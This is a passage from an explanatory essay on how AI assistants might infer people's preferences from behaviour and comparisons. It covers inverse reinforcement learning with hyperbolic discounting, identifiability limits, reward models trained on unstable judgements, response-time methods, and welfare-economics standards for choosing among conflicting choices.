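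A learner that sees someone walk past the gym can't determine whether they dislike exercise or know themselves well. This problem wouldn't arise if the person discounted exponentially. Only under exponential discounting do plans never reverse in this way, so the resolute, naive and sophisticated approaches all lead to the same behaviour.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and Abate consider a best case, in which the learner is given the person's discount function, how noisy their choices are and whether they are resolute, naive or sophisticated. The learner is also given the exact probability of every action in every situation, which would otherwise take unlimited observation to determine. The person follows a version of the Boltzmann rule adapted to their type, in a task that always ends within a fixed number of steps.

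Even so, for any reward function the person might have, another would produce exactly the same behaviour but have different best policies under exponential discounting with a factor of δ. This result requires the person to have some control over the task, meaning that their actions affect the probability of reaching at least one state other than the end. It also requires δ to differ from the weight the person gives to the next period relative to the present. For the discount function 1/(1 + t), that weight is 1/2, so the result excludes only δ = 0.5.

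A second theorem covers most of this exception, with a weaker conclusion. If the person's discount function differs from the exponential form at any delay that could arise, the same ambiguity occurs in at least one task, though not necessarily in all of them. When δ is 0.5, the exponential weight after two periods is 1/4 and the hyperbolic weight is 1/3, so a task with three states is enough to produce the ambiguity.

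The gym shows how this can happen. Imagine another person who enjoys signing up, for a reward of 14, but then feels bad whatever they do. For them, exercising has a reward of −46 and leaving the gym has a reward of −30. The later benefit is still 30, and not joining is still 0. At the start, the full plan is worth

14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1

After joining, exercising is worth −46 + 30/2 = −31, again 1 less than leaving. So this person behaves exactly like the first one, whether both are resolute, both naive or both sophisticated.

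Now suppose the assistant helps by choosing the plan that is best under steady discounting, with a δ of 0.9 per period. For the first person, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3, or 8.9, so the assistant should encourage them to go. For the second, the same plan is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3, or −3.1, so they would be better off staying at home. The assistant can't tell which person it is dealing with, however long it watches them in this gym.

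If the assistant only wanted to predict who will join and who will leave, either set of rewards would do. The ambiguity matters when the assistant tries to correct the person's discounting instead of reproducing it. (Whether it should serve the person who signs up or the one who goes home is a further question.)

Watching the person in a different situation can help. If the first session came two periods after joining instead of one, the plan would be worth about 1.2 to the first person and 6.2 to the second, so with noisy choices the second would join more reliably. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Skalse and Abate, cites earlier work showing that a learner can reduce ambiguity by combining information from several environments, so the assistant has reason to look for the same kind of purchase at several delays. But observing more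 situations doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because a taste and an equivalent mistake can lead to the same choices in every situation.

### Learners with the wrong model

A real assistant won't know its user's discount function. Skalse and Abate also studied learners that assume the wrong one, though in this work both the person and the learner's model of them discount exponentially. They found that even a tiny error in the discount factor removes any guarantee of accuracy.

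Their explanation uses a task in which a person can go straight to the end or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose we add 970 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one period later. For someone with a δ of 0.97, the changes cancel out, because 0.97 × 1,000 is 970. Their behaviour stays the same, so we can't tell from it whether the changes are part of their reward function. With a δ of 0.96, the stop becomes more attractive by 10, and with a δ of 0.98 it becomes less attractive by 10. If we make both changes a thousand times larger, the difference grows to 10,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

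Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that two functions are almost unrelated. A learner whose δ is wrong by any amount can't guarantee an error smaller than 0.5. This holds for all the standard behavioural models, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that large errors are typical. A learner would avoid the error in the example if it assumed that people don't have enormous rewards and penalties that happen to cancel out. This assumption is sensible, but the data can't confirm it. Estimates of δ vary so much with the amount, the delay and the wording of a question that the assistant should expect to need such assumptions.

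A mistake about how people choose can be less harmful. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule will still identify the best actions when the person doesn't follow that rule, as long as they take each available action at least some of the time and the best ones most often. If the learner must also rank all possible policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β, the reliability of the person's choices. If a learner instead assumes that the person always acts optimally, no error in that assumption is safe.

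The naive gym member does not meet the second condition. With a β of 1, they exercise on only 27% of the occasions when they have a membership, even though exercise is the better choice by a wide margin under steady discounting at 0.9. A learner that assumes both the Boltzmann rule and steady discounting will infer from the other 73% of occasions, when the member goes home, that going home is better for them.

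### Inferring preferences and biases together

A learner can compare how well several possible biases explain a person's actions, rather than assuming one bias from the start. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that does this for simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. Each person has utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a level of noise and a discounting type. They either don't discount or are naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The model starts with a probability for every combination of these features, then updates the probabilities based on where the person goes.

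In one case, a person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and they end up there instead. Under the model, either their choices are very noisy or they are naive. If they are naive, they must prefer the café, since they set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. Another person takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. They could be a sophisticated person avoiding temptation, or someone heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

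This approach can reverse the usual conclusion. In a third case, a person chose donuts two times out of three. A standard model would infer that they prefer donuts and treat the one visit to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, which is only slightly better than even, but the probability was higher when the model's starting assumptions included less noise.

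Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour. The participants had already seen evidence that the person liked the café, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the model's inferences about other people resemble the ones people make. It doesn't show that either set of inferences is correct about real people.

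The model's inferences rest on the assumption that the true explanation is among those it includes. Someone who likes donuts more when they can smell them would also set off for the café and stop at the donut shop. On the context-dependent view, that is a real preference, but the model doesn't include this explanation and would classify the behaviour as impatience.

Even with a longer list, the conclusion would sometimes depend on the starting probabilities. Suppose the assistant considers it 60% likely that its user counts losses double by preference and 40% likely that they do so by mistake. Each choice is equally likely under both explanations, so the assistant's probabilities will still be 60% and 40% after the user refuses a thousand gambles.

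A model can therefore predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person wants. This is the central warning about inverse reinforcement learning in a later post on misspecified models, which Evans co-wrote. The 2015 paper gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model that predicts this person's smoking perfectly may still get their values wrong.

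### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a learner might try to discover them from behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this by training a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through a grid. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some were overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

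To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Such a person could still be consistently pursuing the opposite of their reward function, so the team added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts out planning well and departs from that only as far as needed to fit the data. The second is that the learner already knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It learns the person's biases from those tasks and uses them to infer the rewards in the rest.

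Learning the bias led to better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the errors this caused were much larger than the benefit, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. An exact model of planning with a slightly wrong assumption about the person did better. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce these errors, but a better network would still need the same assumptions about people.

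The version with known rewards resembles the earlier correction based on a guaranteed charge, where the assistant also knew the right answer in advance. Both methods assume that the person makes similar errors in different tasks. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

A learner can also easily assume the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A learner that explained everything by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

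### When mistakes help

Someone who never makes mistakes reveals little about how they value the options they reject. Suppose a person values three insurance plans at 2, 1 and 0. If they always choose the best one, the learner finds out which plan is best, but not how the other two compare. If they follow the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, they will choose the plans about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the learner can work out the whole ranking and the gaps between the values. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, within a single environment, noisy choices that follow the Boltzmann rule reveal how the person ranks every possible policy, while optimal choices almost never do.

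Systematic biases can be informative too. Suppose the learner knows that exercising has a reward of −16 and joining has a reward of −1, and wants to know how much a person values the benefit. If the person discounts steadily at 0.9, then joining and exercising shows only that the benefit is worth more than about 19. A naive hyperbolic discounter who joins and then goes home reveals both a lower and an upper limit. The benefit must be worth more than 27, or they wouldn't have joined, and less than 32, or they would have stayed to exercise.

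To calculate these limits, the learner has to know the person's exact bias. If the person left because the gym was crowded, the upper limit would mean nothing. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied many such biases in "Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference". According to Skalse and Abate, the study confirmed that the wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

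### Attitudes to risk

Most IRL methods assume that people maximise their average reward, but some researchers have relaxed this assumption. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Majumdar and colleagues that accounts for sensitivity to risk, and Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 analysis by Singh and colleagues that covers several forms of risk sensitivity. Accounting for risk lets a learner treat caution as a regular feature of someone's choices instead of as noise, but the learner still has to infer where the caution comes from.

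Consider two people who seem equally cautious. One has a square-root utility curve and uses the true probabilities. The other values every dollar equally, but treats a probability p as if it were p². Both would value a chance p of winning $X, and otherwise nothing, at

p² × X

Each of them values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 and a 10% chance of $100 at $1. A learner that saw only gambles with a single prize could not tell these people apart, even with unlimited data. Insurance against a loss of one fixed size raises the same problem, so a long record of warranty purchases might not help either.

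A gamble with two prizes would reveal the difference. Given an even chance of $100 or $36, the person with the square-root curve averages utilities of 10 and 6 to get 8, so the gamble is worth $64 to them. The other person is sure of at least $36 and gives a weight of 0.25 to the chance of an extra $64, so the gamble is worth $52 to them. The learner can use this difference if it assumes that these are the only two possibilities.

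If the assistant respects the curve but treats the distorted probability as a mistake, it should value an even chance of $100 at $25 for a user like the first person and $50 for one like the second. The extra gamble can show that someone distorts probabilities, but not that they would want the assistant to correct this.

### Acting without settling the question

Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data, then act as if it were the true one. They propose keeping all the candidates and choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad.

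The lower deductible costs an extra $100 a year. The user valued it at an average of $138.75, which could be its true value to them, or the true value could be $37.50 and some of their answers careless. If the assistant buys the lower deductible and the true value is $37.50, the user loses $62.50 a year. If it keeps the higher one and the true value is $138.75, the user misses a net benefit of $38.75 a year. The cautious choice is therefore to keep the higher deductible.

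The $38.75 is also the most that the assistant's ignorance could cost. Lazzati and Metelli call this worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a particular decision. If it is too high, the assistant should collect more evidence, perhaps by asking about the guaranteed charge. Data that is inadequate for one decision can be good enough for another, so the assistant can act without identifying the user's whole reward function.

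If the assistant has to report a single value, the method can produce one that neither explanation of the user's answers supports. The figure with the smallest worst-case error is about $88, halfway between the candidates. The assistant can reasonably act on that figure, but it would be wrong to tell the user that it had discovered they value the protection at $88.

The method also gives an unlikely explanation as much influence as a likely one, so the choice of candidates matters a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, without any restrictions, every reward function is a candidate. Whatever the assistant does, its worst-case loss is then at least half of the largest possible loss. Under some of these candidates, the user wants to be as poor as possible and has failed for years to achieve it. Someone has to rule these out before the assistant can use the method to choose a deductible.

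## What does a reward model learn from unstable judgements?

An assistant could also train a reward model on its user's comparisons instead of their actions. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores is the log-odds of a choice, so it measures how reliably the user picks one option over the other. But to buy insurance, the assistant needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. If a person only slightly prefers the good outcome to the mediocre one, the safe action may be better, but a strong preference could justify the risk.

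### Sure sums and slips

Suppose the user picks the larger of two sure sums 99 times in 100, whether the choice is between $100 and $0 or between $110 and $100. The log-odds of 99% are about 4.6. If $0 scores 0, then $100 scores about 4.6 and $110 about 9.2, so the last $10 adds as much to the score as the first $100.

If the assistant then maximises the expected score, it will be indifferent between a sure $100 and an even chance of $110 or nothing, which pays only $55 on average. A utility function x^a produces that indifference only when a is about 7.3, which is extremely risk-seeking. If the user had mistakenly chosen nothing over $100 twice in 100 choices, instead of once, $100 would score 3.9 and $110 would score 8.5, and the assistant would take the gamble.

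The user said nothing about risk. Anyone who prefers more money to less would give the same answers, apart from slips, whatever the shape of their utility curve. The assistant has treated the rate of slips as a measure of utility.

Under the Boltzmann rule, people slip less often when more is at stake, so the assistant can learn about utility from their slips, but only if nothing else affects how often they slip. Other things do affect it. For example, $100 and $110 are easy to compare, so people rarely choose the $100, and that has little to do with how much they want the extra $10.

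Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same point about chatbots in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same score gap, though the second matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum add that datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

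They also prove that no training method can always find the best language model from comparisons that record only which answer is better. For example, one model might be better at a medical question and another at a spelling question. Two developers could agree on the better answer to each question but disagree about which question matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. The proof uses comparisons without slips, so a method might still learn the strength of preferences from slips, if the assumption about what causes them is right.

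Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would hypothetically pay for a better answer. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. The stated amounts carried useful information about how strong the labellers' preferences were. In a test with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts selected the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone.

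Prices still wouldn't reveal a person's attitude to risk, because the method assumes that every dollar is worth the same to that person. For gambles over money, that means assuming the person is indifferent to risk. Prices are also easy to shift with an arbitrary starting number. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work infer strength of preference from choices between lotteries.

### Adding gambles and dates

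To learn about risk from comparisons, the assistant has to include gambles among the options. Suppose the user is equally likely to choose a sure $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0, expected utility theory then implies that $25 has half the utility of $100, as it does on the square-root curve. This inference doesn't depend on how often the user slips, because the log-odds of a 50:50 choice are zero, which means the two options have equal scores at any level of noise.

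The same approach works for delay. If the user is equally likely to choose $90 today and $100 in a year, a year's wait removes 10% of the value, assuming that utility is proportional to money for sums of this size. Comparing payments that arrive on the same date would not show how much value the wait removes.

The assistant also has to require that the scores of gambles follow the expected utility formula. Otherwise, a reward model could give every gamble its own score, which would rank the gambles the user had judged but be a poor guide to new ones. However, the requirement raises Rabin's problem of fitting small and large gambles with one utility curve.

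Comparisons can also leave out how rewards differ from one situation to another, which planning requires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose owner can keep the engine or replace it. The reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the reward for replacing it is −0.5 at either. Rawat calculates the rewards implied by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The gap between keeping and replacing is correct at each mileage, but the implied reward for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, so running a worn engine looks slightly better than running a fresh one.

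This happens because every comparison was between two actions at the same mileage, so the data didn't show which mileage was better. An owner needs to know that before paying for a replacement. Similarly, the assistant could ask its user at 30 which of two holidays they prefer, and ask again at 70, without learning how much spending at 30 they would give up to spend more at 70.

### One person, two wordings

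Even well-chosen comparisons give misleading scores if the answers depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the user chooses between the low deductible, A, and the high deductible, B. When the question mentions the $1,000 they could owe after a burst pipe, they choose A 90% of the time. When it mentions the $100 a year they could save, they choose A 30% of the time. The table shows what a reward model learns if its data doesn't record the wording.

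| Share of answers to the burst-pipe wording | How often the user chooses A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

The reward model ranks A higher when the two wordings supply equal shares of the answers, and B higher when the burst-pipe wording supplies only 20%. The ranking reverses when that share falls below a third. The user is the same in every row, and only the questionnaire changes. Collecting more answers in the same proportions wouldn't help. The score for equal shares also differs from the average of the two wordings' scores, which is 0.67.

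Rawat makes a similar point about pooling comparisons from many people. The resulting score depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons, how they modelled the labels and which loss function they used in training, so it isn't a neutral "human preference".

Pooling can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. Rawat describes a proof by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score each option by a weighted sum of its features, such as a policy's premium and deductible. The proof constructs six options, and every voter ranks one particular option above another. The weights that best fit all the comparisons still rank those two the wrong way round, because the same weights must also fit the comparisons on which the voters disagree. The proof also applies if we replace the voters with different wordings of a question to one person. A user could therefore prefer one policy to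 another under every wording, and the pooled model could still rank them in the opposite order.

If the data records the wording, a flexible reward model can learn a separate score gap for each version, 2.20 and −0.85. It would then predict the user's answers well, but the assistant would still have to decide which answer to act on. Reward models for chatbots receive the text of the prompt, but usually not the rater's mood, the instructions on the screen or the question the rater answered just before.

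### How unstable are the judgements in real datasets?

Few datasets can show whether a person's judgements are stable, because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues were able to check this in PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. They looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%). In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was about 55%.

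These figures probably overstate how unstable the raters were. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so in the rest the rater may have liked one answer better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children at risk.

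The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts in each to be equivalent. On these, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot. They sorted these cases into four categories.

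| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater formed a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
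| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases are in the sample because their scores differed, so they can't show how common each category is among ratings in general. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for generic content such as greetings, so they classed all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. But an inattentive rater could have given the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that behaviour alone isn't always enough to distinguish a missing preference from a very unstable one.

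All of these judgements are about text, and none involves risk or delay. Someone who scores a greeting at random may still care a great deal about their house. The study is good evidence that unstable judgements get into the kind of data used to train reward models, but the assistant can't use it to estimate how unstable its user's attitude to risk is.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from PluriHarms and report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. Splitting the raters in half at random would probably also change some borderline verdicts, so we can't attribute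 every change to inconsistency.

This part of the study also uses "inconsistency" differently, to mean how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person rated. A rater who saw real differences between two privacy questions would therefore seem less consistent than one who gave both the same score.

The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. That may be right, but the consistency measure could produce some of the pattern, because a rater who scores nearly every prompt on a harmful theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Removing the less consistent raters would make the reward model stricter as well as less noisy. It is unclear whether the model would also become more accurate,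 as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

They discuss several objections to their wider argument, including that richer noise models could absorb the inconsistency, for example by giving each rater their own error rate. They reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. A developer might discard a random score for a greeting but keep a constructed preference, which still shows what the rater noticed. They accept that it is often reasonable to treat choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. But that percentage depends on which contexts the developer samples, as the deductible example shows.

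Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and varied with the content and the wording. However, someone can pass an attention check and still rush through a greeting.

A stronger objection is that current methods already work well enough. Errors that average out do little harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that the inconsistencies they found make a trained chatbot worse. They also accept that human feedback may matter less as developers rely more on rewards that a computer can check. But a computer can't check whether a person should dislike risk, so an assistant that manages money would still need human judgements.

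### Asking again

The most direct remedy is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

What the assistant concludes from repeated questions can depend on whether they keep the same wording. If the user in the deductible example answers independently each time, they will give the same answer twice in 82% of repeats with the burst-pipe wording and 58% with the savings wording. If the repeat switches wording, the two answers will match only 34% of the time. An assistant that always mentioned burst pipes would see 82% agreement and could easily conclude that its user had a stable preference for the low deductible.

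Repeating a question may also exaggerate stability if people remember their earlier answers. We also can't use repeated questions to distinguish someone who has no preference from someone who is indifferent between two equally good options, because both may choose at random.

### Replacing the single score

Some researchers replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores. In the deductible example, a distribution with peaks near 2.20 and −0.85 would show a conflict that the average does not. The assistant could then act cautiously or ask the user another question.

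A reward model can't learn this distribution from isolated answers, though. A user who chooses A 60% of the time whatever the wording produces the same record as one who chooses it 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, if the two wordings are equally common. To tell them apart, the assistant needs at least two answers from the same occasion. The steady user would choose A both times on 36% of occasions, and the user who responds to the wording would do so on 45%.

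Other methods don't require one set of scores to explain every comparison. Suppose a user chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three options the same score and lose the cycle. Rawat describes methods that treat training as a game between two versions of a language model and look for a version that no other beats more than half the time. Here, the solution is to choose each option a third of the time. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers many questions, but it doesn't settle which insurance policy a household should buy.

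### Timing the answers

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), cognitive experiments support this link, and earlier research found that a learner needs less data if it uses response times as well as choices.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. A bigger difference in reward makes the evidence build up faster. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version that leads to this equation:

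d = average choice / (2 × average time)

Here d is the difference in reward, and a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. The equation is useful when the person nearly always chooses the same option. The person chooses A 99.8% of the time if d is 6 and practically always if d is 12, so a learner would need thousands of choices to tell the two apart. The average response time is half as long when d is 12, which is much easier to detect.

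But speed also depends on how easy the options are to compare. Most people would choose $110 over $100 almost instantly, so the assistant would again infer a large difference in reward. A reader might also notice a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to find the dangerous sentence in a medical answer. The assistant would then infer that correcting the spelling is worth more than removing the dangerous sentence.

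Response times wouldn't solve the problem of mixed wordings either. If the drift-diffusion model holds for each wording, applying the equation to the pooled answers gives a d of 0.48 when the shares are equal and −0.36 when the mix is 20:80, so the ranking still depends on how the questionnaire mixes the wordings.

Results from real data are mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that ranks each person's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give bigger score gaps to the faster ones. In simulations, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method with 61–83% of the data. But response times were not useful on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, perhaps because the recorded times included rating and justifying the choices as well as making them.

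Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Using people's own ratings of their preference as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement shows how widely people share a preference, which may differ from how strongly any of them holds it. An assistant with one user can't measure agreement.

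### Adapting to a new person

Sun and colleagues combined response times with in-context adaptation, where a trained model receives a few of a new person's choices along with the next question and adjusts its predictions without further training. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can remain wrong about some new people no matter how many choices it receives, unless it also receives response times.

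The simplified network causes this because it reduces all the examples to one average and applies a fixed rule to that average. Under the same assumptions about people, ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's rewards from enough varied choices. The proof that the remedy works also averages response times over many people with identical preferences, but the assistant has only one user.

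The practical test is more relevant because it used gambles. In an earlier experiment, 42 people each made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one item at random from the pair they chose. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model on the choices of most of these people and tested it on the choices of the others.

| Choices seen from the new people | Accuracy without response times | Accuracy with response times |
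|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

So response times can help predict new people's risky choices, at least when the possible outcomes are snacks. The model also had each person's ratings of the foods, so it didn't have to learn their tastes from scratch.

Even accurate adaptation could mislead the assistant. If all 16 examples came from questions about burst pipes, the model would correctly predict that the user will choose the low deductible the next time a question mentions them, but it would have adapted to the wording as much as to the person.

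### When the reward model is the unstable part

A reward model can also change its ranking when the person wouldn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this as a case where rewording two answers reverses the model's ranking but not the person's. The researchers found the words that most affected the reward model's scores and had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms until the ranking flipped. Because they were searching for failures, their results show that harmless rewordings can reverse a ranking, but not how often ordinary ones do.

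In another test, the researchers added a sentence to the worse answer saying it was helpful and safe, and a warning to the better answer saying it might be harmful or misleading. These additions less clearly leave the meaning unchanged, since a person who doesn't know the facts could reasonably trust an answer less after reading such a warning.

The proposed repair uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers identify features that become unusually active after a rewording, then either suppress them or train a small correction to the score. They report that this greatly reduced wrong rankings on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy, without retraining the reward model.

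Before applying a repair like this, the assistant would have to find out whether the user or the reward model had changed. Suppose the score for the low deductible drops when "you pay the first $250" becomes "the first $250 of any claim is yours to pay". The assistant can show the user both versions on different days. If the user chooses the low deductible both times, the reward model is at fault, and repairing it doesn't require deciding what the user really wants. If the user's choice changes with the wording, the reward model may be accurate. Making the model ignore all changes in wording would then hide the conflict, and its score would again depend on the mix of questions in the training data.

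## Which of a person's conflicting choices should count?

A reward model might learn that a user chooses the low deductible when the question mentions burst pipes and the high one when it mentions the annual saving, but an assistant relying on that model can buy only one insurance policy. The assistant has the same problem with a user who joins a gym and then stays at home, because it must favor either the original plan to exercise or the later choice not to.

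More data would confirm that a person's choices conflict, but not show which choice should count. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider a person who picks one option in advance and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was further from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The person's behavior is compatible with both views. Asking the person which choice to follow doesn't help either, because they would have to answer in advance, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made in advance.

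The assistant therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the choices. Behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge what makes people better off when their choices conflict, offers several.

### Correcting mistakes

One approach is to treat the inconsistency as a mistake, work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control, and act on that. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They find it in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* and in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method for removing probability weighting and loss aversion from people's choices.

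Purification works when a question has a right answer. Someone who chooses the more expensive of two complicated electricity tariffs has made a mistake, because the electricity is the same and they would rather pay less. The riskless "mirror" tasks also have right answers.

Many conflicts between choices don't show which choice was the mistake. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. That inconsistency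 doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether better reasoning would remove such conflicts. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy and how enjoyable each option is, but there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, SuperReasoner can give in to the same pull towards the front item that Joe feels without making an error. Removing every error could therefore leave the conflict in place. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological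 shell, and that this agent has no known psychological foundation.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without such an agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This answers the psychological objection, but the assistant still has to choose among several ways of making the attitudes fit. The mug's owner could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

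The same difficulty arises with risk. In a version of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between these two gambles:

- $500,000 for certain
- a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second, which no expected utility function allows. Prospect theory can explain this by giving the step from 99% to 100% more weight than the step from 10% to 11%, and Bleichrodt and his colleagues would correct that weighting as a bias. Infante and colleagues question whether it is an error. People who choose this way have just read that the chance of getting nothing is 1%, and would say so if asked, so acting as if they had misjudged a probability doesn't show that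 they did.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who has to decide for an unconscious patient using a set of inconsistent survey answers may fit a consistent model to them, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The assistant could choose a deductible in the same way.

### Rankings that nothing reverses

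Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the wording, the timing or the other options. The assistant should follow these rankings and accept that it has no guidance on the rest.

Suppose the user would pay up to $140 a year extra for the lower deductible when the question mentions burst pipes, but only up to $60 when it mentions the saving. If the lower deductible cost an extra $50, the user would buy it under both wordings, so the assistant should too. If it cost an extra $150, the user would buy it under neither, so the assistant should keep the higher deductible. At the actual price of $100 extra, the user would buy it under only the first wording, so the rule doesn't settle the choice.

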